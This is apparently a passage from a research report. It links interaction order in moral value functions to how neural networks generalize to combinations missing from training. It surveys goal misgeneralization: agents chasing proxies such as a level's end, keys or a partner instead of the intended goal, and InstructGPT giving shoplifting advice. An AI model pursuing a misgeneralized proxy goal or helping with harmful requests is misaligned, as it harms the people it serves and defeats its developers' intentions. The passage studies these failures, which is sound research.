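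Their initial model was additive. It summed fixed utilities for the characters on each side, then subtracted one penalty if saving that side required the car to swerve and another if the pedestrians there were crossing illegally. If the totals are v₁ and v₂, the probability of saving the first side is e^v₁/(e^v₁ + e^v₂), which depends only on the difference between them. The researchers also trained a neural network with over 3,000 parameters, which could combine the features in any way. On dilemmas not used in training, the additive model correctly predicted 75.6 per cent of individual decisions and the network 76.8 per cent.

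That small advantage suggested that the additive model was missing something systematic. With so many dilemmas, the largest gaps between a model and the data, which are usually where researchers look for missing terms, are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats, while between 11 and 26 per cent did in 44 similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the additive model with the network, which smooths out such noise. Four times, they found the dilemmas where the two disagreed most, worked out what these had in common, added terms for it and refitted the model.

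In the first round, the additive model made a large error on a dilemma in which the car was heading for a human crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. It predicted that 70 per cent of people would let the human die, but only 30 per cent did. In the model, the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in utility between a human and an animal, whereas most people gave humans priority regardless of both. Agrawal and colleagues added a term for choices between humans and animals, and terms for five similar contrasts, such as old against young.

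| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Additive model | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts between groups | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| With two-way conjunctions of contrasts, crossing signal and car's path | 76.4% |
| With three-way conjunctions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Random guessing would predict 50 per cent of the decisions correctly, so the additive model accounts for 25.6 of the final model's 26.8 percentage points above chance. People disagree about many dilemmas, which limits how accurate any model can be. Always predicting the majority's choice would be correct for 80.4 per cent of decisions, but this somewhat overstates the ceiling because it uses the same decisions to find the majority and to test the prediction.

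Agrawal and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with 2,086 new participants to test three of the patterns they had found. The first was that criminals get less priority over animals than other humans do. When the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, 89 per cent of participants saved an ordinary man rather than a dog, but only 65 per cent saved a criminal.

Another pattern involved age, illegal crossing and the presence of an adult. In an additive model, adding the same adult to both sides does not change the predicted choice. But in the Moral Machine data, 64 per cent of people chose to save a boy who was crossing illegally in the car's path over an old man, and only 52 per cent did so when each had another man with him. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking the rules unless an adult is with them. Three of the four predicted differences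 were statistically significant in the new experiment, but the supplementary table shows them in the opposite direction. Unless the table's columns are swapped, the experiment did not replicate the effect.

The last pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal, so nobody could tell whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. When a woman was in the car's path and a man was on the other side, the share of participants who saved her was about half-way between the shares when she crossed legally and when she crossed illegally. When the man was in the car's path, only 14 per cent saved him, well below the half-way figure of 25 per cent. The effect of the signal therefore depended on both the pedestrian's sex and the car's path.

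The order of an effect depends on the list of features used to describe it. Establishing that a dilemma sets humans against animals requires checking every kind of character, so Agrawal and colleagues estimate that contrasts like this one are at least as complex as 20-way interactions among the original features. A person who already has the concept "human" needs only one extra term to express the same contrast. An automatic search of all two-way and three-way interactions among the original features produced 181 terms and an accuracy of only 75.8 per cent.

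### Kagan's objection to adding

Philosophers also compare cases that differ in one feature, but they do it in thought. James Rachels imagined two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns him, while the other finds him already drowning and lets him die. The argument that Rachels drew from this pair has five steps:

1. The cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets die.
2. The two men behave equally badly.
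3. So the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in this pair.
4. A factor that does not matter in one pair of cases does not matter in any.
5. So active euthanasia, which involves killing, is no worse for that reason than passive euthanasia, which involves letting die.

The fourth step contains the mistake that Kagan (1988) is known for identifying in *The additive fallacy*. Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that Kagan thinks such arguments covertly assume that value is additive. Someone can accept the first three steps and still deny that killing contributes the same amount in every case.

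Let K be +1 for killing and −1 for letting die, and let M be +1 for a malicious motive and −1 for a merciful one. If the badness of an act includes the terms wₖK + wₖₘKM, then killing rather than letting die adds 2(wₖ + wₖₘM). With wₖ = 1 and wₖₘ = −1, this is zero for malicious acts and 4 for merciful ones. Both of Rachels's men are malicious, so K and KM are aliases in his pair (they always have the same value), and from the comparison we can estimate only the sum wₖ + wₖₘ. The objection also applies to a philosopher who finds that killing is worse in one pair of cases and concludes that it is worse in all of them.

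Brown replies that Kagan's objection defeats only a naive version of additivity, in which the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. That version is absurd, because if Y is the same as X, the value of X must be twice itself, and so zero. Once the parts no longer overlap, additivity is compatible with almost any ranking of complete situations. It even allows the view, inspired by Kant, that happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when they are vicious. The ±1 polynomial is just as flexible, so the number of features in each term is what matters for a learner.

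### Do reasons keep their weight?

Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view, holism about reasons, which holds that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. An appreciative audience enables the humour to count as a reason for making the remark, and a mood that is too sombre intensifies that reason. If the remark is also offensive, the humour may no longer count in its favour at all. Each of these factors interacts with the humour.

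Atomists, who hold that a reason keeps the same weight in every case, reply that the modifiers are part of the reason. On their view, the full reason is "a funny, inoffensive remark to a receptive audience", which always counts in favour of making the remark. Crisp (2007) adds in *Ethics without reasons?* that Dancy's examples involve reasons that rest on more basic ones. Some basic reasons seem invariant, such as the fact that an action makes an animal suffer.

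The atomist reply lowers the order of the interaction only by treating the combination of facts as a new feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related worry, that reasons made up of many facts may seldom recur. A system with no concept for that combination must still learn it from examples, and the more facts a reason contains, the fewer examples there will be.

Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* raises a problem even for simple cases. In its additive model, each factor is +1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't, and one ought to act if the weighted sum is above zero. If an act is right only when two factors both hold, equal weights work, because the sum is zero when just one holds. But if an act is right when either factor holds, no weights work, because the sums for the two one-factor cases are w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁, which cannot both be positive. If one ought to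 act even when the sum is exactly zero, the either-factor rule works but the both-factors rule fails. Adding a constant like w₀ solves the problem mathematically, but Keeling argues that no plausible modification saves the model as an account of reasons.

Values can follow a pattern even if holism is true. According to the encyclopedia, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people could not judge new cases reliably unless a limited number of reasons, enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways. Critics reply that people may not be so reliable, or may judge reliably without principles. The argument is stronger for a machine that learns from examples. Twenty yes/no features make more than a million combinations, and if the verdicts on them were unrelated, learning some would not help with the rest.

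### Consent, self-defence and fraud

A surgeon's incision causes pain and risk, and without the patient's consent it also violates the patient's rights. Consent removes the violation, but the pain and risk still count, which is why a surgeon should not perform a pointless operation even on a willing patient. The atomist is therefore right about the physical harm, and the holist is right about the violation. If a is 1 when there is an incision and c is 1 when the patient consents, and each is 0 otherwise, the value of the violation is −a + ac, so the interaction cancels the main effect when the patient consents.

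Self-defence also divides in this way. An attacker's injuries still carry some weight, because otherwise a victim who could easily escape would have no reason to do so instead of fighting back. But the weight depends on who is harmed, since most people think a victim may kill an attacker to survive but may not kill an innocent bystander. The permission requires at least that the other person is attacking and that force is necessary and proportionate. Together with the harm itself, these three conditions make a four-way interaction term in 0/1 coding.

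Promises extracted by fraud provide a sharper test. The view that fraud cancels a promise, however solemn, fits ordinary judgement better than the view that fraud outweighs it. An atomist could hold the second view, but then a sufficiently solemn promise should bind despite the fraud. If fraud cancels the promise, the value of keeping it is p − pf, where p stands for the promise and f for the fraud. An atomist can avoid this interaction by making "a promise honestly obtained" the basic feature, but must then recognise honesty in every new case.

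Exceptions can have exceptions. If the person who made the promise discovers the fraud and reaffirms the promise anyway (r), the promise is binding again, and the value becomes p − pf + pfr. Each further level of exception raises the interaction order by one, much as nested branches do in software.

### The order a faithful value function needs

Main effects account for most of the average accuracy in predicting value judgements, provided that the features are well chosen. If fraud, duress and incapacity each affect one promise in a hundred, independently of one another, then about 97 per cent of promises bind, and the rule "keep your promises" is right that often. An additive score with a threshold can also get all the exceptions right if it gives each of the three a large enough negative weight.

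An additive score stops working when an act has several possible justifications, each with its own conditions. Suppose that injuring someone is permissible if the person consents (c) and is competent to do so (k), or if the person is attacking (g) and force is necessary to stop an attack (n). Let the features' weights be C, K, G and N, and let T be the threshold for permissibility. Then C + K and G + N must each be at least T. Injuring an incompetent person who consents but is not attacking is impermissible, even if force is necessary to stop someone else's attack, so C + N must be less than T. Injuring a competent attacker who has not consented is also impermissible if force is unnecessary, so K + G must be less than T. The first two conditions together require C + K + G + N to be at least 2T, but the last two require it to be less than 2T, so no choice of weights and threshold can represent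 this rule.

The rule is ck + gn − ckgn in the four features, so it has order four. If "valid consent" and "legitimate defence" are the features instead, it has order two. A faithful value function over everyday moral concepts therefore seems to need main effects, many two-way and three-way terms for defeaters and their exceptions, and some four-way terms where several conditions must hold together. This is an estimate from examples, since no experiment has measured the order of moral exceptions in general. The order can be far higher in raw features, as it was for "human" in the Moral Machine.

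Even two-way terms matter when the training data lack the relevant combination. Suppose an assistant is trained on honest promises to pay, which it should keep, and on frauds without a promise and cases with neither, where it should pay nothing. A promise obtained by fraud is then an unseen combination of order two. An additive learner gives the promise a weight of one and the fraud a weight of zero, so it pays the fraudster in full.

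## What neural networks assume about combinations they have not seen

An additive learner pays the fraudster because it can only add up the separate contributions of each feature. A neural network with enough units can represent any value function, including one with interactions among all its features. But when a combination is missing from the training data, many functions fit the data equally well, and the network's output for that combination depends on which of them its architecture and training method tend to produce.

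Abbe, Bengio and colleagues isolated this tendency in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2024). They left out certain combinations of yes/no features, trained networks on all the others until they fitted those almost perfectly, and then tested them on the missing ones. Because the training data were noise-free and included every other combination, any error on the missing ones came from how the network generalized to them.

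### The minimum-degree interpolator

An interpolator is a function that matches the training data exactly, and its degree is the order of its highest-order term when inputs are coded as ±1. Abbe and colleagues compare interpolators by the sum of their squared coefficients at the highest order, moving to the next order down whenever the sums are equal. The interpolator with the smallest sums in this comparison is the minimum-degree interpolator. It is unique because the average of two different tied functions would also fit the data and would have a smaller sum of squares.

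In one example, three voters decide by majority, with yes coded as +1 and no as −1, and voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in training. The majority function is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. The minimum-degree interpolator is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2, which matches the majority function on all six vote combinations in training and has no three-way term. If voters 1 and 2 both vote no and voter 3 votes yes, the interpolator gives +1, even though the majority voted no.

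Low-degree bias is the tendency to learn the function that fits the training data with the lowest-order terms possible, or one close to it. Its cause is clearest in a random features model, a network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while training adjusts only the output weights. If the output weights start at zero, gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the fit with the smallest output weights. With d inputs, a term of order k requires squared weights that grow at least as fast as dᵏ. With 15 inputs, each extra order therefore multiplies the required squared weights by roughly 15, so high-order terms appear only where lower-order ones cannot fit the data.

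| Network | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random features model | Proof, for scores that depend on a few of many inputs | Approaches the minimum-degree interpolator as inputs are added |
| Two kinds of linear network | Proof, for additive scores and one feature that never varies in training | Approaches it as the initial weights shrink |
| Transformer with attention in both directions | Experiments with 15 inputs | Very close to it |
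| Two kinds of fully connected nonlinear network | Experiments with 15 inputs | Partly follows it, but keeps some of the higher-order term |

The proof for random features does not cover every type of unit. With the common ReLU unit, for example, a three-way term may be no easier to learn than a four-way one. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac, 2026) proves that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, can generalize well on functions with few, mostly low-order terms, but the proof assumes an idealized training method. The paper notes that earlier evidence came only from experiments and much simpler architectures.

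Most language models use causal attention, in which each position draws only on earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues tested it on the product of two features, one of which never varied in training. They varied where the two features appeared in the input. Without explicit position information, the network kept about half of the two-way term in two of eight placements. With that information, it kept 17 per cent in one placement and at most 2 per cent in the others.

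The bias also weakened when nearly every input mattered. A transformer with four inputs almost recovered a four-way product despite a gap in its data, but no longer did so once a few irrelevant inputs were added. Real situations involve many irrelevant details, so the experiments with many inputs are probably the better guide to them.

### Two features that always coincide

Suppose that x₁ = x₂ in all the training data and the correct score is x₁. Then every function ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ fits the data perfectly, including x₁, x₂ and their average. These functions all have degree one, so the minimum-degree interpolator is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, a² + (1 − a)². That sum is smallest at a = 1/2, which gives the average.

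For the medical-records assistant whose training data never separated clinician status (A) from consent (B), this gives 1/2 + A/4 + B/4. A clinician without consent scores 1/2, midway between sharing and withholding. The mathematics predicts an even split only when the network represents both features equally well. In practice, which feature an agent comes to value depends on other things, such as how easy each is to detect.

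### A combination that never occurs

Now suppose that the training data contain every combination of x₁ and x₂ except x₁ = x₂ = 1. In each of the three remaining cells at least one feature is −1, so

(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = 0,

and therefore x₁x₂ = −1 − x₁ − x₂.

If the intended score is x₁x₂, the minimum-degree interpolator is −1 − x₁ − x₂. It is correct in all three training cells, but in the missing cell, where both features are 1, it gives −3 instead of 1. A transformer in Abbe and colleagues' experiments learned nearly the same function, with the signs of x₁ and x₂ reversed because the missing cell was the one where both features were −1.

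The argument extends to k features with one missing cell. If we code the features so that all are +1 in that cell, the product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + xₖ) is zero in every training cell and 2ᵏ in the missing one. Its highest-order term is x₁x₂…xₖ, with a coefficient of 1. If the intended function has a coefficient c on that term, subtracting c times the product removes the term without changing the score in any training cell, but subtracts 2ᵏc from the score in the missing cell.

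This error is less explosive than it looks. An exception of size d in a single cell has a k-way coefficient of only d/2ᵏ in ±1 coding, so multiplying by 2ᵏ gives back d. The learner simply erases the exception. In 0/1 coding, it fills the missing cell with the sum of all the lower-order terms. For two features, this means

f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0),

which is how a promise obtained by fraud comes to bind. If the learner has also seen promises cancelled by fraud, but never one that the promiser reaffirmed after discovering the fraud, it keeps p − pf and loses pfr. It then treats the reaffirmed promise as void.

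Training data often include few cases that depart from a default in many ways at once. Abbe and colleagues prove that if the data include every case with at most r departures, exactly one function of degree r or less fits them, and they use this result to explain why networks trained on short logical problems fail on longer ones. A learner with low-degree bias will therefore behave as if no exception required more than r departures. If the true score is the product of ten features and r is three, the fitted function's mean squared error is above 7,000, although the true scores are all +1 or −1. A product is an extreme case because changing any one feature reverses the score, and few human values are like that.

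### Features with more than two settings

Many features that matter to values are graded, such as the severity of an injury. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that low-degree bias can fail for such features. They trained a transformer to multiply x₁ and x₂, each of which could be −1, 0 or 1, using only cases in which at least one of the two was 1. The lowest-degree function that fits is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The transformer's coefficients instead settled close to those of a function of degree four:

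½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

The table works out what each function gives in the cells missing from training.

| x₁, x₂ | True product | Lowest-degree function | Degree-four function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1, 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Here the more complicated function is closer to the truth in every missing cell, though it still gets three of the four wrong. The result depended on the size of the training steps. With smaller ones, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, but the transformer again seemed to be learning a function more complex than the lowest-degree one.

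A random features model made a different kind of error when the correct output was always 1 and x₁ was always 1 in training. For yes/no features, the minimum-degree interpolator ignores a feature that never varies, but with graded inputs one version of the model learned 3/5 + (2/5)x₁, so its output would fall to 1/5 if x₁ later became −1. A value can therefore depend on a circumstance that never changed in training, even though the data contain no evidence that it matters. Pushkin and colleagues prove that low-degree bias returns under special conditions, for example when the model's random weights are very small.

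### Interaction orders in trained networks

In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured interactions inside networks trained on ordinary data. They hid parts of an input, such as regions of an image, by replacing them with average values. The interaction between two parts is the output with both visible, minus the two outputs with only one visible, plus the output with neither. This is the coefficient in 0/1 coding, with "hidden" as the baseline, and the formula extends to larger sets of parts. Between 80 and 95 per cent of all possible interactions were almost zero.

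Lower-order interactions transferred better, since their average effects were more similar between training and test data. Higher-order interactions were more likely to change sign when the researchers slightly altered an input to mislead the network. Training on data with more wrong labels strengthened higher-order interactions, which suggests that networks use them partly to memorize individual cases.

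In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a network with ten yes/no inputs to recognize a conjunction of some of them. When the conjunction involved many inputs, the network first learned a mixture of lower-order terms, then learned higher-order ones and gradually corrected its early mistakes. It could correct them because the data contained all 1,024 combinations.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* that interactions that generalize become weaker as order rises, while those that do not are strongest at middle orders. Early in training, networks lost the random interactions they had started with and kept mostly low-order ones. Once they began to overfit, doing better on training data than on test data, new interactions appeared, mainly at middle orders. Random noise also produces mainly middle-order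 interactions, because most possible interactions are of middle order. For example, ten inputs have 252 five-way interactions but only ten main effects. The researchers stress that this is a general trend and that individual interactions can differ.

Both studies used test data from the same source as the training data, so they show only that low-order interactions are more reliable for cases like those in training.

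*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "order" in another sense, to mean the number of other parts of an input that are visible when the interaction between two parts is measured. In networks for images, text, three-dimensional shapes and tables, interactions were all strong when few or nearly all of the other parts were visible, and weak when about half were. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible contexts, which is greatest when about half the parts are visible, so that the training signals from different contexts partly cancel.

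A U-shape does not show that a network relies on interactions among many features. Suppose an input has ten parts and the output depends on a conjunction of four of them. Any two of those four interact only when the other two are visible, which is always true when all eight remaining parts are visible but true in only 21 per cent of contexts where four of the eight are visible. If the output instead requires any one of the four parts, two of them interact only when the other two are hidden. That is always true when none of the remaining parts are visible, and again true in 21 per cent of contexts where four are visible. A network with equal numbers of both rules would show a U-shape with no interaction above order four.

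Deng and colleagues also pushed networks towards particular interaction orders by adding terms to the loss function. The gap in the table is the difference between training and test loss, so a smaller gap means better generalization. The attacks were small changes to the inputs designed to cause errors.

| | Low-order network | Ordinary network | Middle-order network | High-order network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
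| Training loss, small images (AlexNet) | 0.093 | 0.004 | not reported | 0.004 |
| Gap, small images (AlexNet) | 0.384 | 0.580 | not reported | 0.761 |
| Accuracy under attack, census data (5 layers) | 42.4% | 38.2% | 15.9% | 7.3% |
| Accuracy under attack, census data (8 layers) | 44.7% | 39.3% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy under attack, commercial data (5 layers) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 23.7% | 22.0% |

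Networks pushed towards low orders generalized and resisted attacks better, but fitted their training data less closely. On the commercial data, where Deng and colleagues tracked accuracy through training, these effects offset each other, so the versions ended with similar test accuracy. Ordinary networks combine simple effects that transfer well with context-dependent ones that help fit particular cases, so it is too crude to say that they just prefer low orders.

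### Adding up the conjunctions seen in training

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) offers a theory of how such a mixture behaves on new combinations. The theory covers kernel models, which make predictions for a new case based on its similarity to training cases and approximate some wide neural networks. It assumes an ideal representation, in which features are cleanly separated and the similarity of two cases depends only on how many settings they share.

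They prove that such models are conjunction-wise additive, meaning that the score of a new case is the sum of one value for each of its settings and one for each of its conjunctions that occurred in training. With two features, a new pair's only conjunction is the pair itself, which contributes nothing because it never occurred in training. The pair's score is therefore the sum of one value for each feature, whatever interactions the model learned for other pairs.

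This separates tasks that the models can solve from tasks that they cannot:

- Adding two numbers is possible, because each number can have its own value.
- A rule in which the context determines which of two features matters is possible, provided that training paired each context with each setting of the features.
- Inferring that A is equivalent to C because A is equivalent to B and B to C is impossible. For example, if six hospital wards belong to two hospitals and a doctor may see only the records of patients in the same hospital, no sum of a value for the doctor's ward and a value for the patient's ward can express the rule for new pairs.

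The theory predicts two kinds of error even on tasks that a model can solve. One is a memorization leak, in which the model ties part of the answer to the particular combination it saw. Lippl and Stachenfeld give the example of adding numbers from −4 to 4 after training only on pairs that include 0. Suppose 40 per cent of the representation's strength goes to each number and 20 per cent to the pair. Gradient descent spreads each learned sum over all three, and the pair's share is missing when the pair is new. The model fits its training data perfectly, but every new sum is two thirds of its true size, so 3 + 2 gives about 3.3.

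In general, the answers shrink by the factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the share of strength for each single number and p is how many numbers appear in training with every possible partner. In the example, S = 0.4 and p = 1. If p rises to four, m rises from 0.67 to 0.89. A system with this flaw that had learned the badness of two harms separately could underestimate how bad they are together, even if the harms simply add.

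The other error, shortcut bias, occurs when a feature that should not matter by itself predicts most of the training answers. Suppose that an adult's own wishes decide whether a doctor may treat them, while for a child the parent's wishes decide. Training includes no case in which the patient refuses and the parent agrees. Three combinations of wishes remain:

| Patient | Parent | Treat an adult? | Treat a child? |
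|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | yes | yes |
| agrees | refuses | yes | no |
| refuses | refuses | no | no |

"Treat adults but not children" is right in four of these six cases, and a network can memorize the other two. The data include no case where the patient refuses and the parent agrees. In that situation, following the shortcut would mean wrongly treating an unwilling adult and wrongly turning away a child. The network fills the gap in the data with a main effect of age that the intended rule does not contain.

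Lippl and Stachenfeld tested a task with this structure, in which each feature had six settings. Each kernel model got either all the new cases right or all of them wrong, depending on how strongly its representation encoded single features, pairs and whole cases. Three kinds of deep image network scored worse than chance, but they scored better than chance when training omitted fewer combinations, which made the shortcut less accurate. The networks also showed the memorization leak, and a conjunction-wise sum predicted their outputs well. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models.

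A bias toward low-degree functions would have avoided the shortcut. In the yes/no version above, the minimum-degree interpolator is the intended rule, which needs only main effects and two-way terms, whereas the shortcut with memorized exceptions needs a three-way term. The two theories differ because Abbe and colleagues' proof for random features assumes many inputs, which puts a large penalty on high-order terms. With only three features, memorizing whole cases carries little penalty.

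Clean features are not enough for a model to generalize to new combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that the accuracy of image models fell by 27 to 95 per cent on new combinations of visual concepts. Training on more diverse concepts helped. The paper also proves that if a representation is a sum of separate contributions from each concept, a model can generalize perfectly after seeing only two combinations for each concept value.

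### When the bias preserves values and when it erases exceptions

A bias towards low order greatly reduces what a system has to learn from examples. With twenty yes/no features, there are more than a million combinations, but a value function with no terms above order three has only 1,351 coefficients. If the intended values have no higher-order terms, a few thousand well-chosen examples can determine the values of all the other combinations.

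Low-degree bias may also help networks find useful concepts. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) proves that if the inputs derive from d underlying yes/no variables, any task can be expressed with terms of order d or less, however many inputs there are. A rule that looks complex in raw features, such as one about humans and animals in the Moral Machine, may then be simple enough for the bias to favour it. Step-by-step reasoning can have a similar effect, and Lintilhac gives a formal account of why writing out intermediate steps helps transformers generalize on high-order functions. In the medical-records example, one such step would be to decide first whether there is a ground for access.

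The same rule shows how much damage the bias can do. Suppose training includes seven of the rule's eight cells. The learner fills in the last cell with the minimum-degree interpolator and shares the record if the score is above 1/2.

| Missing cell | Intended score | Score filled in | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, consent, emergency | 1 | 2 | right |
| Clinician, consent only | 1 | 0 | wrong |
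| Clinician, emergency only | 1 | 0 | wrong |
| Clinician, neither | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| Non-clinician, consent, emergency | 0 | −1 | right |
| Non-clinician, consent only | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| Non-clinician, emergency only | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| Non-clinician, neither | 0 | −1 | right |

Dropping the small three-way term reverses the decision in five of the eight cases. These errors occur partly because the learner must reproduce scores of exactly 0 and 1. A system trained only to decide correctly could avoid them by applying a threshold to the additive score.

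Low-degree bias therefore preserves an intended value when the lower-order terms give the right decision, as they do when independent reasons add up. But it erases an exception when the missing combination reverses the decision, as with fraud or a reaffirmed promise. Developers can sometimes counteract this bias if they know some of the structure of the right answer. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues penalized a transformer for changing its output when they shuffled its inputs, because input order did not affect the target function. The transformer's error on the missing combinations fell from 8.14 to 0.95.

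Adding the missing case to the training data corrects the score for that case, but not necessarily for similar ones. If the network memorizes the case as a whole, it can fail to apply the exception when an irrelevant detail changes.

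## Goals learned wrongly because two simple features always went together

When two features always occur together in training, a preference for low-order terms cannot help a learner choose between them, because valuing either one requires only a main effect. The earliest experiments on goal misgeneralization created this situation deliberately.

### Coins, cheese and coloured lines

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of each level. The agents learned to head for that end instead of the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places after training, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

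We can treat each place in a level as a case with two features, whether the coin is there and whether it is the right-hand end. In training, a place has both features or neither. A coin in the middle of a level is therefore an unseen combination of order two, although the agent has seen "coin" and "not the end" separately. An agent that values the end instead of the coin has made a mistake of order one, because the difference between its learned value function and the intended one consists of two main effects with opposite signs. The medical-records assistant that relied on consent instead of clinician status made the same kind of mistake.

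Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in between 0 and 20 per cent of levels. Doing so in just 2 per cent of levels cut the rate at which agents ignored the coin by roughly two thirds, and more randomization reduced it further. With the 100,000 training levels that the team normally used, 2 per cent is about 2,000 levels. On each of them, an agent that ignores the coin usually loses the reward, so even a small share of such levels pushes it towards the coin. (Minimax-regret training tries to find such levels automatically.)

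Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. Agents trained only with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they were probably collecting it by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents were slightly attracted to the coin, since they missed it less often than agents unable to see it would have.

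Agents needed more varied training to separate the features in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese in the top right-hand corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, and the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large, perhaps because an agent that heads for the corner will often come close to the cheese, so the two features remain correlated.

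In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so position played no part. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked its way. Koch, Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, and it likewise preferred a yellow star to a red gem (*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

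### Conditions that never changed in training

Some early cases have a different structure. In Keys and Chests, an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Then, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

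Let k be 1 when the agent picks up a key and s be 1 when it still needs another key. The intended value of picking up a key is ks, a two-way interaction. During training s was always 1, so k and ks were aliases. The agent learned k, as low-degree bias predicts, since k is of lower order than ks. Only one feature of the new situation is unfamiliar, a surplus of keys, but the mistake is a missing interaction. This reverses the pattern in CoinRun, where the unseen combination had order two and the mistake had order one.

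Shah and colleagues found similar behaviour in a grid where an agent collects apples and avoids monsters. A shield destroys one monster and is worth nothing once the monsters are gone. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, and when tested in 200-step episodes they kept collecting shields after destroying every monster. They still collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so their goal was between that preference and the intended goal. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced a grid without monsters during training, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

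An agent can also create the unfamiliar condition itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' grids, an agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it chopped so clumsily that there were usually ten trees, and chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became competent, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing. In a version where no trees grew back once all were gone, the damage was permanent.

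InstructGPT, a language model, may be an example. OpenAI trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained few harmful requests, so "be informative" fitted the data as well as "be informative unless the request is harmful". But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so their feedback may have favoured the harmful answer. According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, whether it is an example depends on whether those raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the feedback was right and the model misgeneralized.

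### An agent that follows its partner

The agent that followed a bot around coloured spheres, described at the start of the report, is better evidence that such failures arise naturally. DeepMind (2022), which built the agent, says it did not design this behaviour.

Whenever a partner was present in training, the sphere it was visiting was also the next correct one. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also learned to remember the route. With a partner that took the wrong route, the agent scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

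The agent's input included its past rewards, so it had the information to detect the mistake. An ideal agent would have followed the partner at first, noticed the penalties and then explored for itself. We can describe this intended behaviour as "follow the partner unless doing so brings penalties", in which case the agent failed to learn an interaction. The same failure is a misplaced main effect if we instead describe the behaviour in terms of the sphere the agent should value.

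Shah and colleagues also found a case in which a model learned an interaction that nobody intended. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about arithmetic. Each expression, such as x + y − 3, contained two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

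The intended rule is to answer when every value is known, but Gopher's rule also required it to have asked at least one question. In the examples, the computer did not answer before its first question or between the two questions, so having asked a question made no difference by itself. An additive learner would have given it no weight and learned the intended rule. Low-degree bias therefore does not explain every failure of this kind, at least when a model learns from a few examples in its prompt.

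The table classifies these cases by both kinds of order, using 0/1 coding for the effects.

| Case | Intended to value | Learned to value | Order of unseen combination | What the system got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin | Right-hand end | 2 | Main effects |
| Cheese maze | Cheese | Top right-hand corner | 2 | Main effects |
| Coloured-line maze | Line shape | Yellow | 2 | Main effects |
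| Coloured spheres | Correct sphere | Partner's sphere | 2 | Main effects |
| Keys and chests | Keys when needed | Keys | 1 | Missing two-way interaction |
| Monsters | Shields when monsters are present | Shields | 1 | Missing two-way interaction |
| Trees | Chopping when trees are plentiful | Chopping | 1 | Missing two-way interaction |
| Arithmetic | Answering when values are known | Answering when values are known and after a question | 2 | Unwanted two-way interaction |

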